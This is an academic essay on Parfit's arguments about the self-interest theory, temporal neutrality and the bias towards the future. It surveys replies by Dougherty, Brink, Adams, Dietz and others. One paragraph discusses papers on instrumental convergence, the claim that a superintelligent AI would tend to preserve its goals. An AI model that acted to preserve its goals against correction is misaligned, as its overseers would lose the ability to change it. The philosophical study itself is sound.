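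A prisoner who knows that he cannot escape torture this afternoon does not regard it as he would if it were already over, so we cannot justify caring less about the past merely by saying that we cannot affect it. One might say that the bias towards the near is harmful, because we can act on it, while the bias towards the future is harmless. Parfit replied that an attitude can be bad for us without being irrational, as grief can be. He also thought that the bias towards the future does harm us. Someone without it, whom he called Timeless, would get no relief when an ordeal was over. But as he aged he could enjoy looking back on his life as much as he had once enjoyed looking forward to it, and he would be much less troubled by the approach of death.

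Parfit concluded that a defender of S can take one of two positions, each with a consequence that is hard to believe. The first is to keep temporal neutrality and condemn both biases, which implies that a patient is irrational to be relieved that an operation is over. The defender could attribute this relief to evolution. He would also have to say that it is irrational to give present agony more weight in a decision, though he can allow that we mind agony more while we are suffering it.

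A defender of S could also appeal to the passage of time, the idea that "now" moves into the future and is not just a word for the moment of speaking. Distant future pains will one day be present, but past pains never will be again, so perhaps only past pains have ceased to matter. Parfit left open whether time passes in this sense, but he objected that even if it does, the argument has an implausible implication. Suppose I am in exile and hear that my dying mother faces months of suffering that no drug can relieve. The next day I learn that the suffering has already happened and that she is dead. If past pain does not matter, I should be greatly relieved, as if she had died painlessly. Most of us would be almost as distressed as before, and it is hard to call that irrational.

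### Dougherty's argument against the bias towards the future

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argued that the bias towards the future is irrational. His example is Victoria, who regards five hours of past pleasure or pain as equivalent to one hour still to come. She eats at a restaurant that asks guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Before the meal she looks forward to fifty minutes of pleasure, which she values at a dollar a minute, so she means to pay $50. The meal is as good as she expected, but afterwards those fifty minutes are worth only ten future minutes to her, so she leaves $10.

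Dougherty objects only to Victoria having two prices, not to either price itself. He thinks a person who has to plan how to spend limited resources over a whole life needs a settled view of what an experience is worth. From this he draws his first premise, that if you are indifferent between a sum of money and a future pleasure, you must also be indifferent between the same sum and that pleasure once it is past. His second premise is that indifference must be transitive, so if you are indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, you must be indifferent between A and C. If a past minute and a future minute of pleasure are each worth a dollar to Victoria, she must therefore be indifferent between the two minutes, and so cannot be biased towards the future.

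Anyone who accepts the bias can reject the first premise and say that Victoria ought to pay more for future pleasure. Dougherty admits that this response is reasonable and that the argument is not conclusive. He thinks the argument should still lower our confidence in the bias, because most of us would find Victoria's behaviour irrational if we had not been thinking about the operations.

If Dougherty is right, relief that a pain is over is a natural mistake, as S implies, and the neutral position becomes much easier for defenders of S to hold. The gain is limited, because his argument is about pleasures and pains and so doesn't show that the lapsed desire to be a poet counts. Defenders of CP can also accept his conclusion. And Dougherty compares rising above one's temporal perspective to rising above one's personal perspective, borrowing Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe".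 Neutralists will welcome this comparison, and defenders of S would still have to explain why a rational person must rise above the temporal perspective but not the personal one.

### Conflict with one's future self

Nagel objected that the instrumental theory can give a person reason to "lay traps and insurmountable obstacles" for his future self. The young man in Nagel's example might give away his savings irrevocably so that the conservative he expects to become cannot spend them on status. Twenty years later, he might have reason to work hard to get the money back.

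Parfit answered that P does not contradict itself here, because it never implies that the same act is both rational and irrational for the same person at the same time. The young man need not think that his older self will be irrational. S, like P, gives people reason to lay traps for one another when their interests conflict, so the objection counts against S as well. Parfit accepted that the lack of conflict within a life gives S some theoretical appeal, but said that a morality that gives everyone the same aims has more of it.

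P and S also differ about what someone should do when he can now either protect an aim or let it go. Suppose that the man in the Venice case foresees at thirty that his interest will fade, and that he could bind himself to keep paying. On the instrumental version of P, he has reason to do so, because he now wants Venice to be saved even if he stops caring about it. If he had wanted only the pleasure of helping while he still cared, he would have no such reason. On P, he can also have reason to drop an aim, if that would better serve the other things he now wants.

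On the desire-fulfilment form of S, he should instead take the course that would best fulfil the desires of his whole life, including those that each course would lead him to have. If he would be more successful in some new and easier ambition, S may require him to let his concern for Venice go, even while it is still what he cares about most, because S gives an aim no special weight for being his present one. Under CP, it would also matter whether either aim is worth having.

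In a separate argument, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals at all. They are responding to the claim that a superintelligent AI would tend to preserve whatever goals it had, because keeping a goal makes one better at achieving it. They accept that keeping a goal usually does help. But they argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, since by the time the goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it. A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue, so she is refusing a necessary means to a goal she has. The paper's answer is that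 means-rationality does not forbid an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic objects that the irrationality lies in refusing the means, not in the later failure, and this seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue whatever she wants tomorrow. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also disagrees with the paper's conclusion, using decision theory to argue that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving them.

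## Replies since 1984 and Parfit's later view

Most replies to the Appeal to Full Relativity look for a difference between persons and times that would justify S in treating them differently. Parfit recorded the simplest one.

### "Other people will never be me"

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit had a defender of S raise this objection in reply to Proximus, the man who cares more about the nearer future. The defender argues that the analogy fails because all of Proximus's later times will at some time be "now" for him, but other people will never be "me" for the defender. Parfit granted that this has some force and did not try to refute it. He relied instead on the point that CP can also require temporal neutrality about one's own interests, a claim he labelled (CPS).

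The objection is right that "now" refers to different times as my life goes on, whereas "I", when I say it, always refers to the same person. A pain that I put off until June will eventually have the feature that makes me dread a present pain, but a stranger's pain never will.

But the defender of P asks what I have reason to do now, and in May the June pain is not present. It will be "now" in June, just as the stranger's pain is "mine" from the stranger's position. The objection adds that I shall be the one who is there in June, but both sides already knew that and disagree about what follows from it. Every past time has also been "now" for me, so if being "now" for me at some time were enough, I should care about last year's pains as much as next year's. A defender of S who counts only future times gives weight to a difference in time, which temporal neutrality forbids.

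### Does the asymmetry need an argument?

Adams rejected S because he found the First Argument convincing, but he thought Parfit's arguments about time much less persuasive. On S, it matters who has an experience but not when he has it. Parfit wanted an argument for this asymmetry, and Adams could not see why people who find S plausible should agree that they owe him one. Parfit gives rational importance to pain and not to, say, the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for that either. He thinks that this is obvious and that the asymmetry in S is not, but then the dispute is again about what seems plausible.

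Adams's point seems right against (P2) and (P3), the bolder claims, which require us to treat "I" and "now" alike. Nobody has to accept that requirement merely because the two words work in similar ways. His point is less effective against the Appeal as a defence of P. Parfit compared the two words because a defender of S had argued, on general grounds, that a reason must keep its force over time. If the defender now says that treating them differently is simply plausible, he has no general grounds left to use against P, and has to rely on his judgement about cases like My Heroic Death, where Adams thinks that S gives the wrong answer.

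The history of egoism gives Adams some support. In *The Decline of Egoism*, Shaver (2022) asked why philosophers lost interest in egoism so soon after Sidgwick. Bertrand Russell had argued, by analogy with time, that caring only about one's own good is as unreasonable as caring on Sundays only about one's future Sundays. But Russell assumed that it is always right to produce the most good, and H. A. Prichard and C. D. Broad did not. They thought that a man's relation to his father could by itself justify doing less good rather than more. As Shaver observes, philosophers who think this cannot reject egoism on Russell's grounds. The argument Shaver does find plausible is that there are reasons for acting besides the fact that an act is best for oneself. This argument is close to Parfit's First Argument and does not depend on a comparison with time.

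### Brink's argument from compensation

David Brink defended S with the kind of argument that Adams thought unnecessary. He began the defence in a chapter on egoism and the separateness of persons in *Reading Parfit* (1997) and developed it further in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*. Brink calls S a hybrid because it is neutral about times and relative about persons, and he argues that one principle explains both features.

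Brink took the principle from a familiar objection to utilitarianism. Utilitarians will accept a loss to one person if it brings a larger gain to someone else. John Rawls objected that this extends to a whole society a way of choosing that suits a single person. Robert Nozick added that society is not a larger being that suffers the loss for its own later good. The person who bears the loss has only one life and gets nothing in return. Brink argues that compensation is what matters, and that it requires the giver to also receive. If I give up something now for my own greater good later, I am compensated automatically because I am both giver and receiver, but if I give up something for you, I am compensated only if you do something for me in return.

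The woman in the earlier example must choose between the orchestra (10), the house she will want in ten years (15) and the stranger's treatment (20). If she saves for the house, she gives up 10 and later gets 15. If she pays for the treatment, she gives up 10 and somebody else gets the 20. So Brink has a reason for counting the 15 that does not apply to the 20, which is what Parfit had challenged defenders of S to provide.

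The principle does not justify all of S. It may explain why nobody is required to make a sacrifice that brings him nothing, but S also implies that a person who does make such a sacrifice acts irrationally. The man in My Heroic Death knows that he will get nothing in return and asks for nothing. To call him irrational, Brink would need the stronger principle that nobody has sufficient reason to bear a loss without compensation, which is very nearly S itself. Nozick's complaint does not support that stronger principle. He said that nobody is entitled to force such a loss on a person, which leaves people free to accept one.

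### Parts of a life

Brink considers a counter-argument that uses his own principle. If the woman saves for the house, the woman today goes without the orchestra and the woman in ten years enjoys the house. "Me-now" and "me-later" are different parts of one life, and me-now gets no more from the house than from the stranger's recovery. In *Comments*, a reply to critics, Parfit (1986) had raised a similar doubt based on his view of personal identity. If a person's continued existence consists only in psychological and physical connections, compensation between moments of one life may be as problematic as compensation between people.

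Brink replied that this would still not justify favouring the present. People who refuse to balance one person's loss against another's gain usually conclude that everyone deserves equal concern, perhaps with priority for the worst off. The corresponding conclusion about time is equal concern for every part of a life. This is a fair reply to someone who starts from justice between persons, but the egoist does not. He thinks he may disregard other people except as means to his own good, and the corresponding view about time is that he may disregard other times.

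Brink's more important reply is that parts of a person are unsuitable as givers and receivers. Anyone who divides the person for the sake of full relativity seems to have no reason to stop before reaching momentary slices. But a slice does not last long enough to act or to receive the benefits of an earlier act, let alone to carry out a worthwhile project.

If we stop sooner, at segments that last for months or years, the segments overlap. The moment when the woman decides to save belongs to a segment that ends in five years and to one that ends in twenty. The shorter segment loses the orchestra and ends before she has the house, while the longer one gains overall. We cannot tell whether the sacrifice was compensated until we know which segment made it. Brink therefore takes the whole person as the natural unit. The segments of a life have to share a body and co-operate in any long plan,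 and he compares them to the strands of a rope, which we can pick out but which are less obvious than the rope itself.

Brink argues that a person who lives for eighty years can be the agent even though he is not "all there" at the moment when he acts. A nation can start a war through a few people who act on behalf of the rest, and in the same way the present self can act as the representative of the whole person. This comparison shows how a person spread out over time could act, but not that the present self ought to serve the whole person, since a minister can also ask why he should put his nation before himself, or before the rest of the world.

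Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, agreed that momentary slices are not agents, because deliberation takes time, but thought that longer parts might well be. For any five years of your adult life, we can imagine someone who comes into existence with a body and mind exactly like yours at the start of that period, lives through five years just like yours, and then vanishes. This person would clearly be an agent. If being an agent depends only on what something is like in itself, the five-year part of you is an agent too.

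Dietz did not think this conclusive. One can reply that a part of a larger agent does not count as an agent, or deny that people have temporal parts. But he also suggested that the most basic actions belong to the shortest parts that can perform them. That would give Brink's opponent a principled point at which to stop dividing a person into shorter parts.

### Present interests and present aims

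Most of this debate does not affect Parfit's argument, because P does not require dividing persons into parts. The fully relative theory that Brink attacks, which he calls presentism, holds that an agent has reason to do only what would promote his own present interest. This is close to the Egoism of the Present, which Parfit also rejected. According to P, the agent is the ordinary person who lives for eighty years, and his reasons depend on his present aims, which can be about his old age or the survival of a city. A defender of P can therefore accept everything that Brink says about slices, segments and ropes.

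A defender of CP can also accept Brink's conclusion about time by adding (CPS), and the compensation argument is a good reason to add it. CP and S then differ only on whether concern for one's own good must come first. In *Parfit's P*, an essay in the same 1997 volume, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith discuss P as a class of theories, of which Parfit rejected some and left several versions of CP as candidates. If Brink is right, we should reject any version of P that lets a person ignore his own future good whenever he does not now care about it. The instrumental version allows this, but Parfit had already rejected it.

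In *Eliminating Prudential Reasons*, Worsnip denies that self-interest is a basic source of reasons. He argues that my own well-being gives me reasons only because well-being matters morally, whoever has it, or because I care about mine. His example is a parent who walks for twenty minutes through wind and rain to buy his daughter a hot chocolate. The walk may leave him worse off and he has no duty to go, but going seems reasonable if he cares enough about making her happy.

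If we accept basic reasons of self-interest but deny that a person's aims can give him reasons, then I may give my own well-being more weight than it has morally, but I may not do the same for my daughter's. Worsnip calls this an ugly consequence. He also objects that if self-interest were a basic source of reasons, it would normally be a mistake not to give oneself extra weight, whereas he thinks that people are at most permitted to do so. This goes further than Parfit did in 1984, since CP can require people to care about their own good. If Worsnip is right, compensation explains at most why people may put themselves first.

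### Changing selves and changing ideals

Brink also answered an argument from the later part of Parfit's book, where Parfit did rely on his view of personal identity. Memories, intentions and other psychological connections usually link me more closely to myself next year than to myself in forty years. Parfit argued that I can therefore rationally care less about my more distant future. In *Subjective Prudential Value*, Dufner (2011) defended a similar discount and illustrated it with a rate of 20%. At that rate, one unit of happiness in the distant future counts as 0.8, so it is rational to prefer having it now, but a hundred units of distant grief still count as 80, so it would be foolish to accept them for one unit of happiness today.

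Brink objected that, by this reasoning, an addict has less self-interested reason to give up his addiction if doing so would change him deeply. Yet we expect self-improvement to be prudent. He added that the distant parts of my life are just as much mine even though they are loosely connected with the present.

Parfit had anticipated this last point. All members of an extended family are equally relatives, he said, but my cousin has a weaker claim to my estate than my children. Brink replied that the estate belongs to one member, and that equal shares would seem right if it belonged to the whole family. This reply is good only if my life belongs to the whole of me, as a common estate would belong to the family, so it depends on Brink's earlier claim that the agent is the whole person.

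He treated changes of ideals similarly. Parfit had imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his socialist ideals will fade. The nobleman signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. S seems to require him to moderate his plans for the sake of the man he may become.

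Brink pointed out that such conflicts are often avoidable. Our future ideals depend partly on what we do now, so a young socialist may keep his ideals by acting on them. When a conflict is unavoidable, Brink thinks the right response depends on how valuable the ideals are. If the later ones are better, the agent has reason to act on them even if he cannot yet see it. If both are worthless, he should find others. If they are equally valuable, he should try to make room for both. When that is impossible, he can settle for modest success in each, or pursue one wholeheartedly after giving both an equal chance, for instance by tossing a coin.

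This is a reasonable answer to Nagel's case of the young man who expects to value wealth and status, since his present contempt for them does not determine what they are worth. But it makes reasons depend on the worth of ideals. Someone who holds the desire-fulfilment form of S cannot say this, and must still say whether Parfit had reason to write poems after he had lost the wish to be a poet. The coin toss is also hard to accept. A woman who loves athletics now, and will later love an equally good profession that athletics would rule out, does not seem irrational if she becomes an athlete without tossing a coin.

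### Persons, places and times

Temkin (2019), in *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good*, questions whether we should be neutral in the same way about all the "locations" a good can have. He suggests that we should treat people, space and time differently from one another, sometimes giving priority to people over times and sometimes, more controversially, to times over people.

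If Temkin is right, we cannot assume that whatever holds for persons also holds for times, which weakens the case for (P2). But he is discussing how to assess outcomes, and a theory of what one agent has reason to do might still treat "I" and "now" alike. His conclusions do not favour S either, because S requires that the difference between persons always matter and that the difference between times never matter in itself, while Temkin's priorities vary from case to case.

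Samuel Scheffler has recently challenged temporal neutrality. According to Nagel's review of Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books, Scheffler rejects a detached neutrality about all the points in one's life, and holds that strong attachments to particular people, projects and aims are essential to leading a life. If Scheffler is right, S is wrong about temporal neutrality, the half of the theory that Brink worked hardest to defend. Such attachments can last for decades, so Scheffler is not recommending that people live by the desires of the moment. His view is closer to Parfit's claim that I may care more now about the people I love now.

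### Parfit's later view

Parfit later rejected the desire-based theories that he had used against S. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued against all versions of Subjectivism, the view that what we have reason to do depends on our desires or aims. He instead defended a view that Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, describes as a version of Objectivism.

One of Parfit's arguments concerns agony. Suppose someone could prevent his own future agony, but doing so would serve none of his present desires. Parfit claimed that subjectivists must say he has no reason to prevent it, and he found this impossible to believe. In his view, the nature of agony gives us a reason to want to avoid it, whatever else we want. Smith, who had written on P with Pettit, thinks Parfit's arguments against Subjectivism are mistaken.

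If Parfit was right, the instrumental version of P is false, and so is the deliberative version, which also starts from what the agent would want. CP can survive if the reasons come from whatever makes an aim worth having. But then the man who spent fifty years trying to save Venice did not have a reason to do so just by caring about it. Worsnip finds Parfit's change of mind puzzling and disappointing, because he thinks *Reasons and Persons* made an impressive case that aims and projects give people reasons.

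The change also weakens the attack on S. If desires do not give reasons, Parfit cannot use his comparison between other people's desires and my own future ones to show that reasons are relative to time. I also have a reason now to avoid agony next year, whatever I now want. If this reason has special force for me because the agony will be mine, it is relative to the agent but does not depend on the agent's present aims. (P2) seems to rule out that combination. (P1) is safer, since a doctor's special reason to treat a patient can still end when another doctor takes over.

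In *Conflicting Reasons*, Parfit (2016) returned to the conflict between one's own good and everyone's. Sidgwick had believed that when self-interested and impartial reasons conflict, there is no truth about which are stronger. Parfit thought there are such truths, but that they are imprecise. He held that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, yet self-interest often gives a person sufficient reason for an act that makes the outcome worse, and sometimes for a wrong act. A reason is sufficient if no conflicting reason is stronger, so a person may have sufficient reason for either of two acts. On a view of this kind, a man might be rational whether he saved his own life or gave it up to save several strangers, and there need be no exact number of strangers at which saving himself would become irrational.

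Rabinowicz (2016) took Parfit's own solution to be neutrality about both persons and times. But in *Conflicting Reasons* Parfit allows people to make things go worse merely because they themselves will gain, which a Neutralist cannot allow. He did not return to S either, since on S impartial reasons never outweigh a person's own good. He still held, as in the First Argument of 1984, that it can be rational to die for others, but he no longer needed to add that this is what the hero most wants.
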